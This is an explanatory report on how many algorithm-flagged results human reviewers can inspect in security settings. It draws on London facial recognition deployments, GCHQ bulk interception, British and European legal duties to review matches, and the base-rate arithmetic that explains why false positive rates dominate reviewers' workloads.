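# Human inspection of automated security analytics: how many flagged results people can review, and how algorithmic uncertainty changes the number

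## What is human inspection of an automated security filter?

Human inspection means that a person examines a result that an automated filter has flagged, or the data behind it, before anyone does anything further with the result. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services take in far more messages, faces, travel records and computer alerts than their staff could look at. They use software to process all of it and pick out a small part, and people look at some or all of that part. The general term for such software is automated analytics, meaning algorithmic methods that analyse data and produce results, with or without a person checking them. Some of these methods use machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from examples. Others apply rules that somebody wrote, such as a list of telephone numbers to look for.

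When the software flags someone by mistake, inspection is often the last chance to catch the error before that person is stopped, searched or put under closer surveillance. But software can produce results much faster than people can read them.

### One item through the pipeline

The simplest pipeline has five steps: an agency collects data, software filters it, the software flags some items, a person inspects them, and the agency acts on each one or deletes it. Intelligence services publish almost nothing about how many items reach each step, but London's Metropolitan Police publish a good deal about live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A face scanned on a London street is therefore a convenient example.

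*On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, a Straits Times report, describes a Monday session in Victoria with temporary cameras, warning signs and a police van. The software turned each face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compared it with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, drawn mainly from custody photographs. The process ended there for nearly everyone, because the system destroys the template of any face that doesn't match. Within an hour, an officer in the van received an alert about a possible match. Officers on the street stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go, because the alert concerned court restrictions on him and there was no warrant for his arrest. Half an hour later, officers handcuffed someone after a second alert.

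The Metropolitan Police's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), appears to cover the same session, on 11 May. It records an estimated 21,464 faces, three alerts, all correct, and one arrest. Human inspection took place between the alert and the arrest, first by the officer in the van and then by the officers who spoke to the man on the pavement.

The interception of communications works in much the same way. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), described four stages. First, an agency intercepts communications in bulk and stores them for a time. Second, mostly automated searches apply selectors, such as an email address, or more complex queries. Third, an analyst examines the results. Fourth, the agency keeps the material, uses it and perhaps shares it. The court considered that the intrusion into private life increases with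 each stage, and that safeguards are most needed at the end, when an analyst studies information about a particular person or reads what people wrote.

Real systems are less tidy than either description. The court warned that the stages may overlap or come in a different order, and the results of one analysis can lead an agency to collect more data, which starts the process again. An agency also seldom knows at the outset how useful a dataset will be, so it may lose something useful by deleting the data quickly.

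### The words for a filter's errors

Many filters give each item a score and flag those above a set *threshold*, which was 0.64 for every deployment in the Metropolitan Police's log from January to August 2026. A *false positive* is an item of no interest that the filter flags anyway. For example, the system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker against knife crime, in 2024 and police detained him, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A *miss*, or false negative, is an item of interest that the filter doesn't flag, such as a wanted man who walks past the camera without setting off an alert. The police log has columns for true and false alerts but none for misses, because nobody knows who was missed. The *detection rate* is the share of items of interest that the filter flags. It can't be calculated from a street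 deployment for the same reason, so measuring it requires a trial with people whose identity the testers know in advance.

A deployment at Wood Green in north London on 18 March 2026 illustrates the remaining terms. The cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts. The Metropolitan Police count 20 of these as true, including one that is unconfirmed, and two as false.

- The *base rate* is the share of all screened items that are truly of interest. Here it was at least 20 in 31,360, or about one face in 1,570, and higher if the system missed anyone.
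- The *false positive rate* is the share of items of no interest that the filter flags. Two false alerts among more than 31,000 faces make 0.006%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged results that are truly of interest: 20 out of 22, or 91%.

The figures of 0.006% and 91% describe the same two mistakes. The 0.006% figure matters to shoppers who are not on a watchlist. The officer in the van works with the 91% figure, which means that about one alert in eleven was wrong.

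Precision can be low even when the false positive rate is tiny. During a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, the police scanned 470,000 people, recorded one false alert and made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a newspaper report copied by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false positive rates are almost equal, at two or three in a million, but nearly every alert in Croydon was correct and the only alert at the stations was wrong. The most likely reason is a difference in base rate, with few people on the watchlist, perhaps none, passing through the stations while the cameras ran. The published totals don't rule out that some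 did and the system missed them.

*Algorithm uncertainty* has two senses, which call for different remedies. The first is doubt about a single output. With a threshold of 0.64, a face that scores 0.65 sets off the same alert as one that scores 0.95, although the weaker match is much more likely to be wrong. A person can often settle this kind of doubt by looking at the match.

Algorithmic uncertainty can also mean doubt about how often the algorithm errs, which inspecting one alert more closely cannot resolve. The Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the 10 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's response that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. If false alerts occur independently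 of one another, a count of 10 is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year. Estimates for individual ethnic groups are less precise still, because they rest on fewer alerts.

### The CETaS framework

An agency that wants to run such a filter over private data in the United Kingdom must be able to argue that the intrusion is proportionate, which means roughly that no less intrusive method would do and that the public benefit fairly balances the harm to individuals. In May 2023 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published questions to help people make or test that argument. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), written for the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), groups the questions under six factors. Human inspection is one, alongside datasets,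 results, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.

The framework is based on a literature review, a legal analysis, and interviews and focus groups held between September 2022 and January 2023 with 14 participants from government agencies, law enforcement and legal practice outside government. Participants also judged whether a measure was necessary and proportionate in each of three fictitious scenarios. The authors also drew on their own advisory work, particularly with the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers in the UK. Calder chairs the panel.

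Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, so the findings may not hold elsewhere, and that academics and other outsiders made up a smaller share of it because they sought people with practical experience. Participants gave their personal opinions, not any agency's official position. Janjeva and colleagues also list the details of data volume among the matters that interviewees rarely or never raised, so their questions about how much people can review probably came more from the panel's earlier research and their own judgement than from practitioners. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025), a later study that shares two authors with this one, reached well beyond practitioners through a citizens' panel and a survey of more than 3,000 UK adults, but it examined public attitudes rather than analysts' workload.

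The questions are prompts and are not presented as a complete list. They set no target numbers and do not produce a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate". The interviewees disagreed about how much such an assessment should use numbers. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, builds on the framework and rearranges it by the stages of an AI model's life, from concept to the use of its results. The aid is not binding either. It is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test, and IPCO (2025) added on publication that the panel's advice cannot constrain the Judicial Commissioners, whom the panel exists to advise. The publications listed on IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page include no newer AI framework up to July 2026.

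### Five questions about inspection

Under the heading of human inspection, Janjeva and colleagues first ask when people will review intermediate results, which are the outputs one step of the pipeline passes to the next, and whether they will do so after one automated step or several. In Victoria, a person reviewed the result after a single face comparison. A different system might match names, link the accounts behind them, and score each linked group for risk before anyone looked. By then, two further steps would have relied on any wrong name match.

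People must also be able to understand what they see and act on it. Most officers can make sense of a possible match between two photographs, but an analyst given a risk score of 0.83 with no reasons can do little except accept or ignore it.

A filter's output may inform another decision, or feed another automated system, before a person has inspected it. A careful check at the end of the pipeline then comes too late for some of the consequences. The IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel document lists several ways this can happen. Results may pass without human intervention into another model's training data, into the data that another model analyses, or into datasets from which later collection draws. Current assessments are made case by case, but Janjeva and colleagues thought the danger serious enough to recommend that agencies monitor the combined intrusion of connected systems over time.

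The two remaining questions concern quantity. The first is whether the agency knows how uncertain its algorithms are and, if so, how that uncertainty affects the volume and sensitivity of the data that people must inspect. A less certain filter usually leaves more for people to check, which the paper illustrates with sketched curves. The data can also be more sensitive, because an analyst who cannot settle a doubtful result from a name and a date may have to open the messages themselves, and their writer may turn out to be of no interest. The second question is whether the planned inspection is feasible, including whether there is an upper bound on the amount of data that people can review and how many people the work would need.

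### Why uncertainty and feasibility depend on each other

An agency cannot tell whether its analysts can review every flagged message without a good enough estimate of how often the filter flags messages wrongly. In a hypothetical case, a filter screens a million messages a day, and ten analysts can each properly read 100 flagged messages a day, or 1,000 in total. Assume that messages of real interest are too rare to affect the count much. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of messages, the analysts receive about 500 a day and can read them all. At 0.2%, they receive about 2,000 and can read only half. If the agency knows only that the rate is somewhere between those two figures, it cannot tell whether the analysts will keep up, even if it knows exactly how many messages they can read.

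The number of results a team can review also limits how much uncertainty an agency can tolerate, so a filter that is good enough for a team of fifty may be useless to a team of five. If 2,000 results arrive and the team can read only 1,000, the agency can raise the threshold, which shortens the queue but misses more items of interest. It can also leave part of the queue unread, hire more people, or delay using the tool until further tests have reduced the uncertainty.

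Urgency makes the problem worse. Janjeva and colleagues quote earlier CETaS research in which intelligence analysts generally regarded a miss as the most serious error and were likely to tolerate more false positives when time was short or the stakes were high. That preference is reasonable when an attack may be close, but it lowers the threshold for flagging and lengthens the queue just when people have the least time to read it. Janjeva and colleagues add that too many false positives can draw investigators away from the real culprits.

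IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel asks whether human inspection is achievable, or whether results are too numerous or arrive too fast. It also wants inspection to be minimal. This conflicts with the wish for more checking, because each result a person opens to guard against error also exposes part of somebody's private life to a stranger.

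## Where in the pipeline do people look, and what does the law require of them?

Some laws protect privacy by limiting when an official may open a flagged item, as British interception law mostly does. Others, such as European Union law on airline passengers, require an official to check a machine's match before an agency acts on it. Neither the British nor the EU law sets how many items one person may inspect in a day.

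### The British pipeline in 2015

In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked intelligence documents, and critics concluded that GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, was collecting everyone's messages. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, made up of nine MPs and peers with access to secret material, investigated. Its report, *Privacy and Security* (2015), describes in unusual detail how a message travels from the cable to an analyst's screen. The report covers practice in 2014 and early 2015, under a law that Parliament has since replaced, so it is not a guide to GCHQ's present systems.

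The report concerns bulk interception, which GCHQ used both to follow people it already suspected and to find unknown threats. The law confined it to "external" communications, those with at least one end outside the UK, although messages between people in Britain could be intercepted along with them.

GCHQ first chose which communications links to tap. About 100,000 links, known as bearers, made up the core of the internet, and each could carry up to 10 gigabits a second. GCHQ could reach a small percentage of them and tapped only a fraction of those at any one time. It chose them by surveying traffic for a few seconds or minutes at a time and judging which links were most likely to carry something useful. The Committee attributes the limit to resources, which it says in a footnote included analytical capability as well as technology and money. The number of people available to study the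 results therefore affected collection before any software had filtered a message.

GCHQ then ran two main systems on the links it had chosen. One compared passing traffic with a list of simple selectors, which are specific identifiers belonging to known targets. It collected every communication that matched and discarded the rest. Analysts sorted the matches to decide which to read.

The other system looked for more complicated patterns on fewer links. It first applied rules for keeping or discarding traffic, which removed most of it. Computers then searched the remainder using several criteria at once, perhaps three or four. The Committee considered these searches safer because an item that meets four conditions is less likely to be a false positive than an item that meets one, but it gave no error rate. Analysts could write their own searches but could not browse freely.

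The complex searches produced an index, a table of results that the Committee compared to a page of internet search results. An analyst read the entries, ranked them and decided which items to open. Analysts could not open items that were not in the index.

| Step | Who or what decides | What the public can read | What the Committee redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing links | GCHQ staff | About 100,000 links exist | The share GCHQ could tap, and the share it did tap |
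| Simple selectors | Software | Traffic that doesn't match is discarded | The number of selectors, targets and items collected |
| Sorting the matches | Analysts | Analysts never look at the vast majority | The exact percentage, and the items read each day |
| Selection rules and complex searches | Software, with some searches written by analysts | The rules discard most of the traffic | The number of rules, items kept and items listed |
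| Opening items from the index | Analysts | Analysts can open only listed items | The items opened each day |

People therefore chose the links and wrote some of the searches at the start of the pipeline, and much later read a few of the results at the end. Software handled nearly everything in between.

### Too many messages from known targets

The Committee's most important finding for review capacity is that GCHQ did not read the vast majority of the items collected by simple selectors. Every item was tied to a specific target, but there were still too many to examine. The Committee called the percentage striking but redacted the figure.

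Inaccurate matching probably does not explain most of that overload. A selector can identify a target's account almost perfectly and still collect many messages that do not help an investigation. Suppose a target sends 200 messages a day and two of them concern a plot. Precision is 100% if "of interest" means that the target sent the message, but 1% if it means that the message helps the investigation. A more accurate selector would shorten the queue only if GCHQ were also collecting messages from the wrong people.

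A useful message that the software flags but nobody opens is also a miss, and the filter's detection rate does not include it. The published text gives neither the criteria analysts used to choose what to read nor an estimate of how much useful material they passed over.

The redactions leave only the units of some figures. The links that GCHQ tapped carried some number of "billions" of communications a day, and analysts examined some number of "thousand" items. If each missing number is between 1 and 999, analysts opened between about one item in a thousand and one in a billion. That range supports the Committee's conclusion that GCHQ was not reading everyone's email, but it is far too wide to show how many analysts the task needed or how long each could spend on an item.

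The Committee removes a figure only when an agency shows that publication would cause damage, and the Prime Minister receives the full version. The public still has to take some of the Committee's conclusions on trust. GCHQ supplied case studies to show that bulk interception worked, but the three that the Committee included are replaced with asterisks in the published report.

A count of opened messages would also have missed part of what analysts did. The Committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ valued bulk interception mainly for information about communications, such as who contacted whom, when and where, and for other characteristics derived from their content. Analysts mostly used this information to find patterns. Someone studying a chart of a suspect's contacts may learn a good deal about dozens of people without opening an email.

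### What officials have published since

Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016, partly because the Committee had complained that the old law was needlessly complicated. A government minister still issues each bulk interception warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge, must now approve the decision.

The current *Interception of communications code of practice*, in force since June 2025, briefly describes the pipeline in terms that closely resemble the 2015 description. GCHQ or another intelligence service chooses links, systems filter out the traffic least likely to be useful, and further complex searches may pick out the most valuable items. Authorised staff can examine only what remains. The code gives no figures for these steps. It confirms that the intelligence services discover threats mainly by analysing data about communications, which it calls secondary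 data, and that they combine such data from many warrants to do so.

Official statistics give the number of bulk interception warrants, but not how many communications were collected or read. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the Judicial Commissioners considered 27 of these warrants in 2024 and approved them all. The Committee reported 19 in 2015, but that was the number held at one time, whereas 27 is the total for a year in which warrants lasted six months. The law doesn't limit how many communications one warrant can cover, and the code gives the example of a warrant for everything that travels along a particular cable.

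The change in an analyst's permitted reasons for opening an item is better documented. In 2015 a secret certificate listed these reasons in categories that the Committee found very general. One covered material providing intelligence on terrorism, "including, but not limited to" a list of examples. The 2016 Act replaced the certificate with operational purposes, which must be more detailed than the statute's broad grounds, such as national security. A minister approves each purpose, the Committee sees the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it every year.

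The list may still be too general. IPCO has discussed with the government whether the purposes could be more specific, and it noted that no agency had ever applied to modify one. It suggested that the descriptions might be so broad that they never need changing, or that agencies might need broad wording to respond quickly in a crisis. Under the code, most bulk interception warrants are expected to include the full range of purposes, so the list does little to distinguish one warrant from another.

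### British rules on opening an item

The central British rule is section 152 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which governs "selection for examination", the point at which someone picks material to study from everything intercepted. The selection must serve an operational purpose named in the warrant and be necessary and proportionate in all the circumstances.

People in the British Islands have extra protection. An analyst may not use criteria that refer to an individual known to be there to find the content of that person's messages unless the agency has a separate targeted examination warrant. Ministers and judges approved 104 such warrants for intercepted material in 2024, according to IPCO. If a target enters the British Islands, or turns out to have been there already, a senior officer can authorise the examination to continue, but only until the end of the fifth working day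 after the agency finds out.

The code turns these principles into a routine for the analyst:

- Before opening an item, the analyst records why access is necessary and proportionate, which purpose it serves, and why any intrusion on other people is justified. As far as possible, the system should block access until that record exists.
- Analysts receive regular training and hold access only for defined periods.
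- The agency audits the records and must report any breach of the safeguards to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors make their own checks.
- Anyone who deliberately selects material in a way they know or believe to be against the rules commits an offence.

Writing this record takes time. In an invented example, an analyst who needs two minutes to write a justification and three to read a message spends 40% of the working day on paperwork. Every estimate of review capacity in a system like this has to include the time spent on justification. A rule that protects privacy by slowing the analyst down also leaves more of the queue unread.

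These rules do not require anyone to inspect a result. An agency that collects a million items and opens none of them has not breached section 152. Under the code, automated systems should carry out the selection for examination where that is technically possible. This makes sense as a protection against curious officials browsing private messages, but it is less reassuring if the danger is a faulty search that nobody checks.

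Section 152 also sets no limit on how many items an analyst may open and no minimum standard for how carefully they read them. It does not require an agency to establish whether there is an upper bound on what its staff can review, which Janjeva and colleagues thought an agency should know. The test applies to each selection, so ten thousand selections might each pass it without anyone examining the total. The minister and the judge do weigh proportionality for the warrant as a whole, but the code's list of what a warrant application should contain does not include the number of items that people are expected to open.

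### The European Court of Human Rights

In *Big Brother Watch* (May 2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found that the older British system lacked sufficient safeguards from the first stage to the last. The system had violated the right to privacy for three reasons. A minister had authorised the warrants without independent approval. Warrant applications had not described the categories of selectors that GCHQ would use. GCHQ had also added selectors linked to identifiable individuals without prior internal authorisation.

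Two of those three faults concern selectors, so the court wanted people to scrutinise the filter's instructions before the filter ran. This takes much less work than reading results, because an official can examine a selector once and the decision applies to every message it catches. But an official who approves a list of email addresses does not learn how many useless messages the list will bring in. A complex search with four criteria is even harder to judge from its wording alone.

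The court also expects states to define procedures for selecting, examining and using intercepted material, but it did not set a maximum number of items or an acceptable error rate.

Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, regard this focus on procedure as the judgment's main weakness. They argue that the court has stopped asking whether mass surveillance is proportionate and now asks only whether a state has the right safeguards. As a result, they argue, national security has become an exception to the right to privacy, when it should be one of several reasons for limiting that right. In their view, governments can also use the judgment as a clear guide to making a surveillance system look lawful. They place more hope in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment on access to encrypted messages, which they read as supporting a core of privacy that no security interest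 can override.

Judges can verify a procedure from documents, but the volumes and error rates needed for a numerical judgment are mostly secret, which explains the court's approach. The objection still stands, because an agency can follow every procedure and record a reason for each item opened, yet still run a filter that exposes thousands of people to a human reader for every threat it finds.

### European duties to check a match

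In the EU, the clearest duty to inspect flagged results applies to airline passenger data. Airlines send booking records to a national passenger information unit, which automatically compares them with databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The directive that created the system requires a person to review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in June 2022 (case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*), but only on a strict reading, partly because automated matching wrongly flags a substantial number of passengers.

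The court held that member states must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes in question. The criteria must also help reviewers notice discrimination. If the review does not produce reasonable grounds for suspicion, the unit must not transfer the result to the police or another authority. Reviewers must document their work so that others can later check whether it was lawful. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

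The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process or its criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that individual review may be pointless if nobody can tell why a program produced a match. The reviewer might confirm that the name on the booking is right, but could not check whether the suspicion was justified.

Under this duty, a passenger information unit that receives more matches than it can review may not send the surplus to the police unreviewed, whereas GCHQ's analysts could leave a matched message unread. The unit has to hire more reviewers, tighten the criteria, or let matches wait until some of the passengers have landed and left the airport. The court did not say how long a proper review takes, so a unit under pressure can also nominally comply by reviewing every match very quickly.

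The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a wider range of systems. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests, though awareness alone may not prevent people from missing the machine's errors. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

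For remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. Checking every result twice would halve the capacity of the ten analysts in the earlier example, from 1,000 results a day to 500.

The exceptions cover the uses for which security agencies are most likely to need them. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act doesn't apply at all to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could use a face-matching system without the second reviewer that a shopping centre would need. If an agency uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies.

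These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and the other listed uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

American policy has been less stable. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework of minimum practices for high-impact uses. It required agencies to train the people who operated such systems, guard against excessive reliance on the output, and provide appropriate human consideration or oversight of decisions based on it. The framework let agencies decide what counted as appropriate, and allowed officials to waive some of the requirements. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that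 had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of measures taken under it. The framework is therefore better evidence of what American officials thought human review should involve in 2024 than of what the law requires of agencies now.

### Does a machine intrude less than a reader?

Both kinds of rule depend on a disputed assumption about where the intrusion takes place. If software scans a message, finds nothing and deletes it, a defender of bulk interception can say nobody has learned anything about the writer. The Intelligence and Security Committee relied heavily on this idea when it reassured the public that only a tiny fraction of collected items are "ever seen by human eyes". On that view, the analyst is the main threat to privacy, and a good filter protects people by keeping their messages from the analyst.

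Four campaign groups rejected this in evidence to the Committee. Isabella Sankey of Liberty argued that interception by a machine is already an infringement, even if no person processes the message. The groups also warned of a chilling effect, in which people become more guarded because the state might be collecting what they write. This effect doesn't depend on how many messages analysts open, since writers cannot know which ones will be chosen. The Committee's report does not measure whether people become more guarded in this way.

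Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what privacy protects. If it protects people from being known by strangers, collecting a message that nobody reads does its writer little harm. Duroy and Scheinin describe privacy as a person's freedom to choose what information to share and with whom. On that definition, an agency overrides the choice as soon as it copies a message, and a person reading it later adds to the harm. The European Court of Human Rights took a middle position in *Big Brother Watch*, holding that the right to privacy applies from the start, but that intercepting a message and discarding it at once is not a particularly significant interference.

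The Committee's members asked the campaigners whether they would still oppose bulk interception if it had demonstrably prevented terrorist attacks. They said they would, and Sankey said the risk was part of living in a free society. The Committee refused to accept that some attacks should happen for the sake of privacy, and said that most of the British public would agree with it. The exchange did not settle whether bulk interception prevents attacks that narrower methods would miss. The Committee based its belief that it does on secret evidence. Duroy and Scheinin cite an EU-funded project, SURVEILLE, whose experts in 2015 rated mass surveillance as extremely intrusive and at best moderately useful. Those ratings were structured judgements about particular scenarios rather than counts of plots detected.

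Human inspection complicates the defence of machine processing. Suppose that a filter flags 1,000 messages and 950 of them are innocent. If analysts read them all, 950 innocent people lose some privacy. If nobody reads them and the agency acts on the software's output alone, the same 950 people may be questioned at a border or put on a watchlist. Inspection is clearly the lesser harm when the next step is an arrest. It is harder to justify when the agency will only store the result for a month and then delete it, because the reading may then be the greatest intrusion on the writer.

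How much a review intrudes on someone's privacy also depends on the kind of data. An officer who compares two photographs of a face learns little about the person beyond whether the photographs match, while an analyst who reads a week of someone's messages may learn about an illness or an affair. GCHQ's index suggests a compromise, in which the analyst reads a summary first and opens the item only if the summary justifies it. A short summary better protects the privacy of the person who wrote the messages, but it makes the analyst more likely to make mistakes.

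Cheap computing weakens the argument that unread messages are harmless. In 2015 the shortage of analysts protected privacy in practice, whatever the law allowed, because analysts left most messages unopened, even those of known targets. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports a concern that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was previously possible. IPCO has said it will pay particular attention to whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion. If only human reading counted as intrusion, an agency whose software summarised every message on a cable would appear to intrude less than one whose analysts opened a thousand messages.

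### What the British public thinks

In 2025 Powell and colleagues published what their universities presented as the first comparison of public attitudes to human and machine processing for national security. The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online on 31 October and in November 2024, and weighted the answers to represent the population, according to its *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025). It also questioned another group of 519 people aged 18 to 24. A citizens' panel of 33 discussed the subject separately.

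Support for national security agencies collecting and processing personal data was high but depended on the purpose. Tech Monitor reports that 79% supported it for investigating terrorism and serious crime, 75% for detecting foreign spies, and 69% for criminal investigations involving suspected connections. People were warier of predictive tools, with 28% opposed to using personal data to train software that predicts behaviour.

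Support also varied with age and circumstances. Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security* reports that half of people aged 18 to 34 supported the agencies' processing of public social media posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Support was 52% among vulnerable adults, ten points lower than among others. An agency that justified a programme by the national average would overlook the doubts of people who may have more to fear from a mistake.

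A random sample of 3,035 has a margin of error of less than two percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences between purposes. It is less certain what the respondents had in mind. Computer Weekly notes that the study found low public awareness of the agencies' work, and a person who supports "processing" in a survey may never have considered whether an analyst will read the result. The panel gave people time to think about such questions, but 33 people are too few to represent the country.

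Neither the survey nor the panel showed the public clearly taking a side on whether human or machine inspection is more intrusive. An agency therefore cannot tell from the support figures whether people would prefer a second human check or one fewer person reading their data.

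## How many results will a filter flag?

The number of results that a filter flags depends on how many items it screens (N), the base rate (b), the detection rate (d) and the false positive rate (f). Some flagged items are of interest and the rest are mistakes, so the total is the sum of the two:

**Flagged = N × [b × d + (1 − b) × f]**

The filter correctly flags N × b × d results and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f.

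Suppose an agency screens 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are of interest, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

- The filter correctly flags 90 of the 100 messages of interest and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 messages, or about 10,000.
- In total it flags about 10,090 messages a day. Its precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%.

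Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is low. This filter classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them.

A precision of 0.9% is still far better than chance. Analysts who read 10,090 random messages a day would find one of interest about every ten days, compared with 90 a day among the messages the filter flags.

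The 0.1% applies to messages rather than people. Somebody who sends 50 innocent messages a day would have about 18 flagged in a year if the mistakes were spread evenly. They probably wouldn't be, because a filter that misreads a dialect or the jargon of a trade would repeatedly flag the people who use it.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

When the base rate is low, almost every message is innocent, so the total number flagged is close to N × f. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

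| Filter | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.0% |
| Twice as many messages of interest | 180 | 10,000 | 10,180 | 1.8% |
| False positive rate of 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 | 1.8% |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |

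Perfect detection would add ten flags, or 0.1% of the workload, although those ten may be the most valuable messages of the day. Halving the false positive rate would almost halve the workload. The false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, roughly 110 times lower than in the original filter, for half the flags to be correct.

Reviewers can also learn very little about the threat from the size of the queue. On a day with no messages of interest, the filter would still flag about 10,000. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100 each day, so nobody could tell from the total whether it included the 90 correct flags.

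### False alarms in computer security

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge how much a positive result means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen computers that produced a million log records a day. He treated every ten records as one event and assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gave two intrusions among 100,000 events. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the software would raise about one false alarm a day. Even if it caught every intrusion, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) would be only 67%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, its precision would still be 58%. With a false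 positive rate of one in 1,000, however, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and its precision would be 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

His standard also assumed that a lone security officer would soon ignore the alarms if about half were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting the alarms even sooner.

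Axelsson then compared his standard with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. He doubted how well the good results would carry over to real networks. The largest test used simulated traffic, and its detectors were much worse at catching attacks that were new to them.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still regard the low base rate as a main reason security staff face more false alarms than they can handle. They cite measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. That precision is about 90 times lower than the hypothetical message filter's, although a single operation may not be typical.

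### Data mining for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered searching large databases for patterns of behaviour that might identify terrorists before they attacked. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that this would fail. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

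Jonas and Harper based their case partly on the base rate. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a population of 300 million, investigators have about three million innocent suspects. They also doubted that anyone could build a good filter. Credit card companies learn to spot fraud from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. If the software looked for unusual behaviour instead, terrorists could escape it by acting normally.

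Their main example was a list made shortly after the attacks by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. He searched for Muslims whose circumstances he considered suspicious, and his list named 1,200 people, including five of the 19 hijackers. A precision of 0.4% is remarkable when the target is 19 people in a country of 300 million. But 1,195 of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. Because he had that knowledge, the list does not show that he could have found the hijackers beforehand.

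Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, replied in his evidence to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted the arithmetic and gave a similar example, in which a 99.9% accurate filter applied to 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, would flag 2,997 of the terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he objected to the assumption that an agency would run one filter over the whole population and treat everyone it flagged as a suspect. He said real systems start with a smaller group at higher risk, use several filters in turn, and treat a flag only as a reason to look further.

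Taipale also thought software could learn from the activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. These are far more common than attacks, so they would supply more examples, but most people who steal identities are not terrorists. A filter could become very good at finding identity theft and still have low precision for terrorism.

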